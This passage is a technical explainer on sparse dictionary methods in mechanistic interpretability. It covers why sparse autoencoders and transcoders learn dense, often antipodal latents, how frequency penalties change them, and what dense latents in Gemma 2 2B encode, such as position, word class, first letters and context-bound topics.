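# Dense latents and non-sparse structure in language models, and whether they limit sparse explanations

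## How sparse decomposition works and what "dense" means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal activity. A language model computes lists of thousands of unlabelled numbers for each fragment of text it processes. Sparse decomposition, a widely used method for interpreting these numbers, rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers then look for a meaning in each entry, such as a language, a landmark or a tone of voice.

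Sparse decomposition falls short in two ways. Some dictionary entries are active on between a tenth and half of all text, far more often than text mentions any particular landmark. The sum of the active entries also never exactly matches the network's original activity, so part of that activity remains unexplained. People use the word "dense" for both problems, so its meaning varies.

### Inside a transformer

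Almost every current language model is a transformer. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, $d$ is 4,096. The residual stream is a running vector at each token position. It starts as the token's assigned vector, and every layer reads from it and adds to it.

Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads move information between positions: for each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to $d$ numbers. If one leaves out the rescaling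 steps between layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum of the token's starting vector $h_0$ and everything the layers have added:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. These logits determine the probabilities of the next token. Because the layers only add to the residual stream, a researcher can trace a logit back to the components that contributed to it.

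### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are poor units for an explanation because a single neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

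*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features share one number. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0), and the network stores only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is on, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, which happens with probability $p^2$, because they then cancel to zero and look absent. A reader of $h$ therefore recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance. This share is 99% when each feature is on 1% of the time, 57% at 30%, and zero at 50%, where sharing the number is no better than storing one feature and dropping the other.

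Superposition works well for rare features but badly for common ones, because a quantity that the network uses on nearly every token would almost constantly interfere with the features it overlaps with. This is a reason to expect such quantities to look different from the rest, whatever method one uses to find them. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, however. Bricken and colleagues ruled it out in some models by training them so that only one neuron could be active at a time, and still found polysemantic neurons.

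### The sparse autoencoder

If features are rare and overlap, the natural remedy is to look for a long list of directions of which only a few are in use at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a list by rebuilding activation vectors. Its encoder turns a vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

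Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and $S$ is a penalty on activity in $z$, with a strength $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and each latent has one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ as its direction. "Latent" is the word for what the dictionary contains, and "feature" for what the model itself represents; whether the two coincide is an empirical matter. Dictionaries are large. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses one with 65,536 latents for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

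Two numbers summarise an SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the share of activation variance that the reconstruction misses: the mean squared error divided by the error one would get by always guessing the average activation. The function $\sigma$ decides which latents count as active, and three choices are common:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and passes the rest. It usually goes with a penalty on the sum of the activations (L1), which stands in for L0 but also shrinks every activation towards zero.
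- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the others, which fixes L0 in advance and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold that training sets separately for each latent, and leaves larger values untouched; it goes with a direct penalty on L0.

An SAE with lower reconstruction error can be less useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one latent per token, by giving each possible vector its own entry, but would explain nothing. At the other extreme, as the number of active latents approaches $d$, reconstruction becomes trivial and the latents start to fire very often. A useful SAE sits between these extremes. Researchers want parts that a person can understand, and they use sparsity as a stand-in for that. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues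 (2025) doubt that sparsity is a good stand-in. They argue that under enough pressure towards sparsity, dictionaries split one concept among several latents or let a specific latent absorb part of a general one.

Whatever its settings, an SAE leaves a residue, which is the activation minus its reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$. Researchers who want to study latents without disturbing the model add the residue back to the reconstruction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, replaces the residual stream after each layer with the decoded latents plus a fixed $e$, which leaves the model's output unchanged.

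### From activations to computation

An SAE describes the state of the network at one place, but not how one state leads to the next. For that, researchers use a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts the outputs of several later layers.

The gain is that connections between latents become easy to calculate. If an early latent $i$ has activation $z_i$ and writes along the direction $D_i$, and a later latent $j$ reads along the direction $u_j$, then the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

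$$z_i \cdot \langle D_i, u_j \rangle$$

The first factor changes with the text. The second is a fixed number that one can compute from the transcoders' weights alone.

Researchers use such contributions to build a circuit graph (or attribution graph) for a single prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the procedure, which first replaces every MLP with its transcoder plus a correction equal to the transcoder's error on that prompt, then freezes the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The resulting model is linear enough for researchers to compute the effect of every node on every later node. The nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the output logits and the corrections, which are called error nodes.

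With its error nodes, the graph reproduces the model's output on the prompt exactly by construction, even if the transcoder is useless. An error node contains what Sharkey and colleagues call "everything else", and nobody can inspect it latent by latent. Researchers therefore score the graph by how much influence avoids these nodes. The completeness score measures, at each node, the share of incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only paths from input to output that never touch an error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.90 on completeness and 0.62 on replacement for its best transcoder. Replacement is lower because a path can avoid error nodes at most steps and still pass through one. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what moved along the attention weights but not why a head attended where it did.

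### Ablation, patching and steering

A graph or list of latents is a hypothesis about the model. To test it, researchers change something inside the network and watch the output.

Ablation removes a component by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to a value from an unrelated text. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which ablating a French-detecting neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore detect French without the model's predictions depending much on it. However, a small effect doesn't prove that a component normally contributes little, because later layers can sometimes compensate for its removal.

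Patching copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one activation from the second run into the first changes the answer to "Rome", that activation carries the information about the place. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model writes. Steering with one such direction can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that the direction is the only way the model represents refusal, or a complete account of it.

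### Three meanings of "dense"

"Dense" most often refers to how frequently a latent is active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a dense latent as one that is active on more than about 10% of tokens. One example in the paper is a latent that tracks how far the current token is from the start of the sentence. Every token has such a distance, so we would expect the latent to fire often. Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, two latents with nearly opposite directions that together encode one signed quantity.

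Dense latents make up a tiny fraction of a dictionary but a much larger share of the latents active on a typical token. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that in dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06%, or under 80, fired on more than 10% of tokens. It also found these latents harder to interpret than the others. L0, the average number of latents active per token, is the sum of all the latents' firing rates, so 70 dense latents would add at least 7 to it. Typical TopK dictionaries allow between 32 and 150 active latents per token. A latent's firing rate depends partly on the dictionary, however, because a lower threshold makes the same direction fire more often with no change in the model.

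"Dense" can also mean that a signal is spread over many dimensions. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses it this way when it describes SAEs as projecting "dense" residual-stream activations into a sparse basis. For example, if two neurons each store one feature, rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The rotation loses no information and keeps the two directions at right angles, so rotating back restores one feature per neuron. This kind of spread depends on the choice of coordinates, and an SAE can undo it.

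In the third meaning, a computation is dense if it uses many components on every input. A simple example is the rescaling between a transformer's layers, which in many models divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. That number depends on all 4,096 coordinates on every token, but the step is still easy to understand because one formula describes it. A non-decomposable computation, which nobody can split, on any given input, into a small number of separately understandable parts, would be more troubling. An example would be an answer produced by small contributions from a thousand neurons, none of which has a role that makes sense alone.

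The first meaning does not imply the other two. The sentence-position latent fires on more than a tenth of tokens, but its direction could lie along a single coordinate and a single attention head could compute it. Conversely, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge rarely fires, even if its direction is nonzero in all 4,096 coordinates. So if a latent is active half the time, we can infer little from that about how the model computes it or whether anyone could understand that computation.

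A dense latent found by a sparse method may be a by-product of training the dictionary that corresponds to nothing in the model. It may also represent a simple variable that is always present, such as position in the text, which a sparse dictionary describes awkwardly but a person can explain in a sentence. Or it may be part of a structure that no sparse method can break down. These possibilities are harder to tell apart in the residue, the part of the model's activations that the dictionary leaves out, because any dense structure there has no latents to inspect.

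## Why dictionaries learn latents that fire on most tokens

Dense latents first looked like a defect. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson write that their team had often assumed the activations of these latents were "uninterpretable noise or background activation". This was a reasonable guess, since dense latents are neither sparse nor easy to interpret.

There is now good evidence both that training does little to discourage frequent latents and that they reflect something in the model's activations.

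### The cost of a frequent latent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, explained in 2025 why the usual penalty lets frequent latents through. Since L0 is the sum of the firing rates, a dictionary of $M$ latents, in which latent $i$ fires on a share $f_i$ of tokens and the average share is $\bar f$, pays an average penalty per token of

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_0 = \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i = \lambda M \bar f$$

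This expression depends only on the mean firing rate. Ten latents that each fire on half of all tokens incur a penalty of $5\lambda$ per token, and so do 5,000 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. The same holds for TopK dictionaries, because $k$ fixes the sum of the firing rates but not how it is distributed across latents.

A latent's benefit also scales with its firing rate. Suppose a quantity has an average squared size of $\sigma^2$ on the tokens where it is present. A latent for it removes roughly $\sigma^2$ of squared error on each of those tokens and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty. The latent therefore lowers the total loss if $\sigma^2$ exceeds $\lambda$, whether the quantity is present on 1% of tokens or on all of them. So if a model's activations contain a large quantity that is always present, we should expect an L0-trained dictionary to learn latents for it.

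### One signed quantity, two latents

Suppose the model writes a number $s$ along a fixed direction $v$ on every token, and $s$ is negative about as often as it is positive. In most SAEs a latent's activation can't be negative, so a latent with direction $v$ rebuilds only the positive values. Adding a latent with the opposite direction solves the problem:

$$z_+ = \max(s, 0), \qquad z_- = \max(-s, 0), \qquad s\,v = z_+\,v + z_-\,(-v)$$

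When $s$ is 0.7, $z_+$ is 0.7 and $z_-$ is 0. When $s$ is −0.4, $z_+$ is 0 and $z_-$ is 0.4. Each latent in this antipodal pair fires on about half of all tokens, and since they never fire together, the pair uses one active slot per token.

A single latent could also represent $s$ by using the decoder's fixed offset. If $s$ runs from −1 to 1, the SAE can set the offset to $-v$ and give the latent the value $s + 1$, which is never negative. That too uses one slot per token. However, when $s$ is close to zero, both latents in the pair can be inactive with almost no added reconstruction error, while the single latent can be inactive only when $s$ is close to −1. The pair therefore uses fewer slots on average if most values of $s$ are near zero. An L1 penalty, which grows with the size of activations, favours the pair more strongly. If $s$ is spread evenly over its range, the pair's total activation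 averages 0.5 and the single latent's averages 1.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves a general version of this for dictionaries with an L1 penalty. When the data vary along a single line, an optimal dictionary needs at most two latents, and if it uses two, they point in opposite directions. A small clump of extreme values does not get its own latent. When the penalty is weak, a variable that is active on less than half of the data gets one latent, and a variable that is active more often gets two.

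The threshold comes from the decoder's offset. Under a weak L1 penalty, the best offset is the median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. If a variable sits at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, the median is that minimum, so all other values lie on one side of it and the dictionary can represent them with one direction. Otherwise, values lie on both sides and the dictionary needs two directions. Because the median divides the data in half, neither latent in a pair should fire on more than half of tokens, which is roughly the top of the observed range for dense latents.

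Dorrell's proof suggests that replacing the L0 penalty with an L1 penalty would not entirely remove dense latents. L1 training can leave out values close to the offset, so a weak signal may get no latent, but a strong one still gets its pair of latents. In a discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the method's developers guessed, without checking, that this change would remove dense latents.

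The proof covers an idealised encoder and one variable at a time. With several variables and an unlimited dictionary, Dorrell's analysis predicts no dense latents. Whenever two latents are active on the same token, a single latent pointing along their sum could rebuild the same vector with less total activation, so in the limit every data point gets its own latent. Theory thus predicts dense pairs in dictionaries of limited width, which includes every dictionary trained so far, but it doesn't specify the width at which the pairs should start to break up.

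The pairing also depends on the ban on negative activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) introduced a dictionary that keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, so one latent can cover both ends of an axis. Dorrell reports that antipodal pairs disappear in such dictionaries. This saves space, because splitting by sign uses two dictionary entries for every two-way axis (*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). But it doesn't make the latents sparse, since a signed latent for $s$ would fire on nearly every token, while each member of a pair fires on half.

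Signed latents also have a drawback. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), AbsTopK, which allows signed latents, gave the most stable dictionaries in tests on language and vision models but reconstructed the activations worse than ordinary TopK, contrary to earlier work.

### Antipodal pairs in trained dictionaries

Sun and colleagues measured how common such pairs are. They worked mainly with Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The SAEs they used had about 16,000 latents each and read the residual stream. They also trained TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and on GPT-2 Small, an older model from OpenAI. For each latent $i$ they computed an antipodality score:

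$$a_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\right) \cdot \cos\!\left(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\right)$$

If another latent $j$ has encoder and decoder directions nearly opposite to the first latent's, both cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Two near-copies of a latent would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked and found that high scores came only from opposite pairs.

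The score rose strongly with firing rate, and most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend was the same for JumpReLU and TopK, for both models, and at an earlier layer of Gemma. This fits well with the idea that the dictionaries store signed quantities, each along its own line. Counting dense latents therefore overstates how much dense structure there is, because a hundred latents in exactly opposite pairs span only fifty dimensions.

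### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Dense latents could come in pairs and still be an artefact of training. Training doesn't penalize frequent latents more than rare ones, so it might produce some dense latents from any data. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained an SAE, zeroed the part of every activation that lay in the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

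At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned far fewer dense latents than the original or the control. Sun and colleagues describe the number as virtually none. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in their place. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, whose number leveled off within about the first 100,000 steps of the runs for this experiment.

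This is the best evidence that dense latents come from something in the activations, but the control matched only the number of latents removed, not the amount of signal. A direction active on a third of tokens will often carry more variance than one active on a thousandth, though it is hard to say how large the imbalance was here. A workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, found that dense latents align with the directions in which activations vary most, but Sun and colleagues later found that this held clearly for only one pair. The experiment also covered only the final layer, which has more dense latents than layers in the middle of the model.

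A more basic limit is that the experiment locates the source of dense latents but doesn't show what that source consists of. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of many sparse features. Such a mixture would also disappear when its subspace is removed, so the result can't distinguish it from a variable that is truly always present.

A related workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, compared SAEs trained from different random seeds. The dense latents spanned much the same subspace in each run, though the individual latents differed. This can happen even if the latents reflect real features, because sparsity doesn't determine which directions the individual dense latents take within that subspace.

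Suppose two independent features lie at right angles and each is present on 1% of tokens. A dictionary with one latent per feature has about 0.02 active latents per token. If we rotate both latents by 45 degrees, almost every appearance of either feature needs both latents, so the average doubles to about 0.04. The L0 penalty therefore favours the original directions. If both quantities are instead present on every token, a pair of opposite latents along each original direction gives two active latents per token, and so does a pair along each rotated direction. Reconstruction is equally good in both cases, so the L0 objective doesn't favour the original directions, and each training run can settle on different ones.

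Sun and colleagues also conclude that dense latents may span the model's dense variables without lining up with them. A latent that seems meaningless may mix two quantities that would each be easy to describe, and one with a plausible label may also contain much that the label doesn't cover. Studying the whole subspace is therefore safer than naming latents one at a time.

The same workshop paper found that dense latents are unusually similar in direction to the SAE's offset. This may be because a latent in that direction lets the dictionary adjust the offset's length for each token.

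### Penalising frequency directly

Smith and colleagues took a different approach, which was to change the penalty so that frequent latents cost more. They kept the L0 term and added a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate. Up to constants, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i \left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

where $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term starts to dominate. Far below $f_0$ the penalty is almost the same as plain L0, and far above it the cost grows quadratically. The table works this out for $f_0 = 10\%$ and three sets of latents that each use one slot per token on average.

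| Latents | L0 penalty | With the frequency term |
|---|---|---|
| One antipodal pair, each latent firing on 50% of tokens | $1\lambda$ | $6\lambda$ |
| 20 latents, each firing on 5% | $1\lambda$ | $1.5\lambda$ |
| 1,000 latents, each firing on 0.1% | $1\lambda$ | $1.01\lambda$ |

They tested the penalty on dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. It largely eliminated latents that fired on more than about 10% of tokens and left the rest of the frequency distribution nearly unchanged. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, but it still compared well with TopK and with gated SAEs, an older design that computes separately whether a latent activates and how strongly.

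To measure interpretability, Smith and colleagues gave a language model examples of texts on which a latent did and didn't fire, and asked it for an explanation. The language model then estimated how strongly the latent would fire on other texts. The latent's score was the rank correlation between these estimates and the true activations.

The average score depends heavily on how latents are weighted. Suppose nearly all of a dictionary's latents each detect one specific pair of adjacent tokens, while a small group of uninterpretable latents does most of the reconstruction. This dictionary would get an excellent average score if every latent counted equally. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each latent by how often it fires, which comes closer to measuring whether the latents that fire on a typical token are interpretable.

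With equal weights, Smith and colleagues saw no clear pattern. With frequency weights, the new penalty matched or somewhat outperformed the standard one, although gated SAEs scored best at low L0. Most dictionaries scored lower as L0 rose, but the scores of the frequency-penalised ones rose again beyond a certain point. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

They were unsure whether the penalty was an improvement. They hadn't tried the new dictionaries on practical tasks such as steering, and they thought some frequent latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody had yet interpreted. They also worried that the penalty might only split each dense latent into several rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret, "sweeping the problem under the rug".

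That worry is serious because, as the table shows, training can cut the penalty from $6\lambda$ to $1.5\lambda$ by replacing an antipodal pair with 20 latents that split its tokens, without changing the number of slots in use. A latent for "early in the sentence" could become one for the start of sentences about sport, another for the start of comments in code, and so on. Each would fire less often and look more specific, and might well get a higher interpretability score, but the dictionary would no longer contain the variable the model itself uses.

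A reader argued in the published discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the DeepMind report that introduces the penalty, that frequent latents might be directions in a dense subspace, and that splitting them could move the dictionary further from the model's features even as the scores improved. The reader also called the penalty ad hoc, unlike the standard sparsity loss, which at least relates to how briefly one can describe the activations.

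One of the developers replied that this was quite plausible and that they had published the penalty as an idea for others to try. Another defended ad hoc training methods in general, as long as the evaluation measures what one cares about. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores measure that. The doubt seems right here, because these scores measure how well someone can predict when a latent fires, and a latent that captures only a fragment of a dense variable can still score well.

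A better test would check whether the fragments together still span the subspace that Sun and colleagues found. If they do, the penalty has only changed how the dictionary divides up the signal. Otherwise, the signal has probably moved into the residue, which could account for some of the extra reconstruction error.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) has since made the penalty part of a widely available set of tools, with dictionaries for all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained the dictionaries with one penalty that holds L0 near a chosen target and a second on frequent latents. An aggressive setting of the second penalty could eliminate all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. In the dictionaries they scored for interpretability, the more frequent latents still did slightly worse than the rare ones.

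The *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries for Gemma 3 were trained with a frequency penalty that removed dense latents, so the absence of these latents is no evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense variables. A proper replication of the work of Sun and colleagues on Gemma 3 would need new dictionaries trained without the penalty. Their detailed evidence still comes from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small.

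Other training methods should make frequent latents easier to interpret rather than rarer. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct activations using only its first few latents, then again using larger and larger sets, which pushes common concepts towards the front of the dictionary. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* predicts that this will yield more meaningful dense latents, because in ordinary dictionaries the more specific latents take over parts of a common concept. It gives one example from Gemma 2 2B, a latent that fires very noisily on prepositions and similar words. McDougall and colleagues also used Matryoshka training, but combined it with a frequency penalty that discourages dense latents.

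### Dense latents in a transcoder

These dictionaries all reconstruct activations, but Chen and Batson studied a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents that Anthropic had trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They inspected the ten latents that fired most often and found plausible interpretations for six, mostly related to grammar and punctuation. They were surprised to find any interpretable dense latents, because they had expected such a large dictionary to split them into latents that fire less often.

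They found no antipodal pairs when they compared latents by the cosine similarity of everything each one writes across all layers. The two latents with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for possible ends of sentences or clauses, had a similarity of only −0.14. An antipodal pair in an SAE would have a similarity close to −1. The dense latents for content words, newlines and commas even pointed in similar directions, with similarities of around 0.5.

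Anthropic's explanation is that SAEs and transcoders solve different problems. An SAE has to rebuild the value of $s$, and the vectors for $s = 1$ and $s = -1$ are opposite by definition. A transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's response to $s$. The MLP might prepare for a full stop and a capital letter when a sentence is about to end and do something unrelated otherwise, so its outputs don't have to be opposites. Antipodal pairs therefore show how an SAE stores a signed quantity, but we can't infer from them that the model computes with two opposed parts.

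The comparison is loose. Haiku is a different model from Gemma 2 2B, the transcoder is far larger than the SAEs that Sun and colleagues studied, and Chen and Batson examined only ten latents, in a post that Anthropic asked readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Even so, dense latents appeared under a different training objective and in a dictionary with 30 million entries, so they are less likely to be a quirk of SAEs. Chen and Batson suggest that each of the four latents they couldn't interpret may cover part of a subspace that would make more sense as a whole.

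## What the dense latents encode: position, topic, word class and first letters

Dense latents reflect something in a model's activations. To find out what, Sun and colleagues examined the dense latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and sorted as many as they could into six classes, using an automated test for each class. The table lists five of these classes. The sixth contains latents that affect how confident the model is in its next-token predictions.

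| Class | Test | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Above 0.4 in either direction |
| Word class | How well "is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb" predicts that the latent fires | AUC above 0.75 |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 tokens the latent promotes (or suppresses) most that begin with the same character | At least 90% |
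| First principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction in which activations vary most | Above 0.75 |
| Context-binding | Share of topic changes under steering that go the intended way | Above 75% |

The researchers picked the cutoffs by hand to give an overview, and they don't expect the tests to be perfect. When a latent passed more than one test, they used the label from the test they trusted most.

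### Position in the text

To find position latents, Sun and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and measured how far the residual stream extended along each dense latent's direction at every token. They then computed the rank correlation between this projection and the number of tokens since the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Rank correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, even if the relationship isn't linear, so it can detect a signal that changes quickly at the start of a sentence and then levels off.

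A few latents stood out for each boundary. At layer 5, latent 4341 responds to the beginnings of sentences, latent 8680 to the beginnings of paragraphs, and latent 697 tracks position in the whole text. Line breaks added only for formatting did not affect latent 8680, which suggests that it follows real paragraph structure. Tracking how long a sentence has run helps a model predict full stops.

However, sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart because line breaks and full stops tend to occur together. Latents that correlate with one distance usually correlate with the other, and a single latent may mix the two. The cutoff is also lenient, since at a correlation of 0.4, distance accounts for only 16% of the variance in ranks (0.4² = 0.16).

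*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) also found position latents in MolFormer, which reads molecules as strings of characters, with no sentences or paragraphs. One latent that responds to the brackets closing a branch of the molecule had an average rank correlation of −0.99 with position. Some of these latents respond to only one kind of token, such as a carbon atom, so they combine position with token type and need not be dense. When the team rewrote molecules in an unusual but valid order, the early-layer latents that changed most were mainly position latents.

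### Word class

For word class, Sun and colleagues used 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with a grammatical tag on every word. They checked how well each tag predicted whether a latent fired, using a score called AUC. When the predictor is a simple yes or no, as here, the AUC is the average of two shares:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{in the category} \mid \text{fires}) + P(\text{not in the category} \mid \text{doesn't fire})\right]$$

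A useless category scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Even fairly broad tags didn't score high enough, so the researchers combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a single category of "meaningful words". Many dense latents in the early layers scored about 0.8 on it. Some of that score may come from having tried several categories before choosing this one.

A score of 0.8 also leaves many exceptions. At layer 2, latent 15089 fires on meaningful words, and its antipodal partner, 13092, fires on function words such as "the" and "in". But 13092 also fires on proper nouns, which count as meaningful words in the test.

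Some support comes from another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the content-word latent was the most frequently active in Anthropic's transcoder. However, Anthropic's researchers compared it with latents for phrase-level meaning in earlier work on dense latents, so they may not have seen it as purely grammatical.

Finer grammatical distinctions seem to involve many latents. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for 17 word classes in an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on a late layer of Llama 3 8B. For each class, they selected the smallest group of top-ranked latents such that 95% of the class's tokens activated at least one latent in the group. The groups contained 498 latents in total, and a classifier using only these identified the right class for nearly 90% of tokens.

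The groups overlapped a good deal. The average was 0.27 on a measure that would be 1 if only a class's own group fired on its tokens, and 0.06 if all 17 groups fired equally often. Bondielli and colleagues included latents of every firing rate, so their result doesn't directly test the dense ones. But it is consistent with a few dense latents encoding the broad split between content words and function words, while many rarer latents encode the details.

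### First letters and the direction of greatest variance

Alphabet latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by when they fire. Sun and colleagues multiplied each latent's direction by the unembedding matrix, which gives its direct effect on the logit of every token. At layer 25, the last layer, they found 114 latents for which at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens began with the same character. Of these latents, 21 fired on more than 10% of tokens, and those 21 made up a fifth of all dense latents at that layer.

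Latent 30 fires on 16% of tokens, and 99 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with T. Other latents are more specific. One fires on only 0.6% of tokens and mainly affects tokens that begin with "br". Earlier research had found latents for the first letter of the current token, but these latents concern the first letters of the next token.

The test is well suited to the last layer, where the residual stream is converted almost directly into logits. At earlier layers, a latent can also affect the output through later layers, and the test would miss those effects. This is one reason to be cautious about the finding that alphabet latents are dense only at the last layer. The test also doesn't show why a latent for T fires on a sixth of all tokens.

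The principal-component label is even less informative about meaning, because it describes only the direction in which the latents point. The class contains just the antipodal pair aligned with the first component. When Sun and colleagues changed the dictionary's size or L0 at layer 12, the pair remained and few others like it appeared. Nobody has found a clear interpretation of what the pair represents.

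### Context-binding latents

The most surprising class contains latents whose topic seems to change from one text to the next. They are most common in the middle layers, where some dense latents fire on long runs of consecutive tokens. If a latent fired at random on a share $f$ of tokens, its runs would last $1/(1-f)$ tokens on average, or about 1.4 tokens for one active on 30% of them. Sun and colleagues compared each latent's average run length with this baseline to find those with unusually long runs.

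*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions, which makes long runs of activation notable. An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, so it can't produce these runs by carrying information over from earlier tokens. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that a language model's activations correlate strongly with the recent context, so a signal that lasts for a whole passage is plausible.

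At layer 12, latents 7541 and 2009 form an antipodal pair. In one text, 7541 fires on facts about a casino and 2009 on passages about the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 fires on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. Given five examples of 7541 from a single text, a language model produced specific explanations, such as that the latent fires on mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. Given examples from different texts, it produced vague ones, such as that the latent fires on lists of related items.

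Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction works as a register, a storage slot whose contents depend on the text. Suppose the model writes a number $s$ along a direction $v$. In the casino text, a positive $s$ could mean that the current topic is the casino, and a negative $s$ that it is the sale. The two topics need not be opposites, and in the next text the same signs could stand for a different pair. To use $s$, later layers would also need information about which topic each sign currently stands for, which the model would have to store somewhere else.

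They tested this idea by steering:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a text and collected the phrases on which each latent in the pair fired for five or more tokens in a row.
2. The model continued the text normally.
3. It then continued the text again with steering towards each latent. At the newest token, the researchers removed the pair's direction from the residual stream and added one latent's direction, at twice the strength it had shown in that text.
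4. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.

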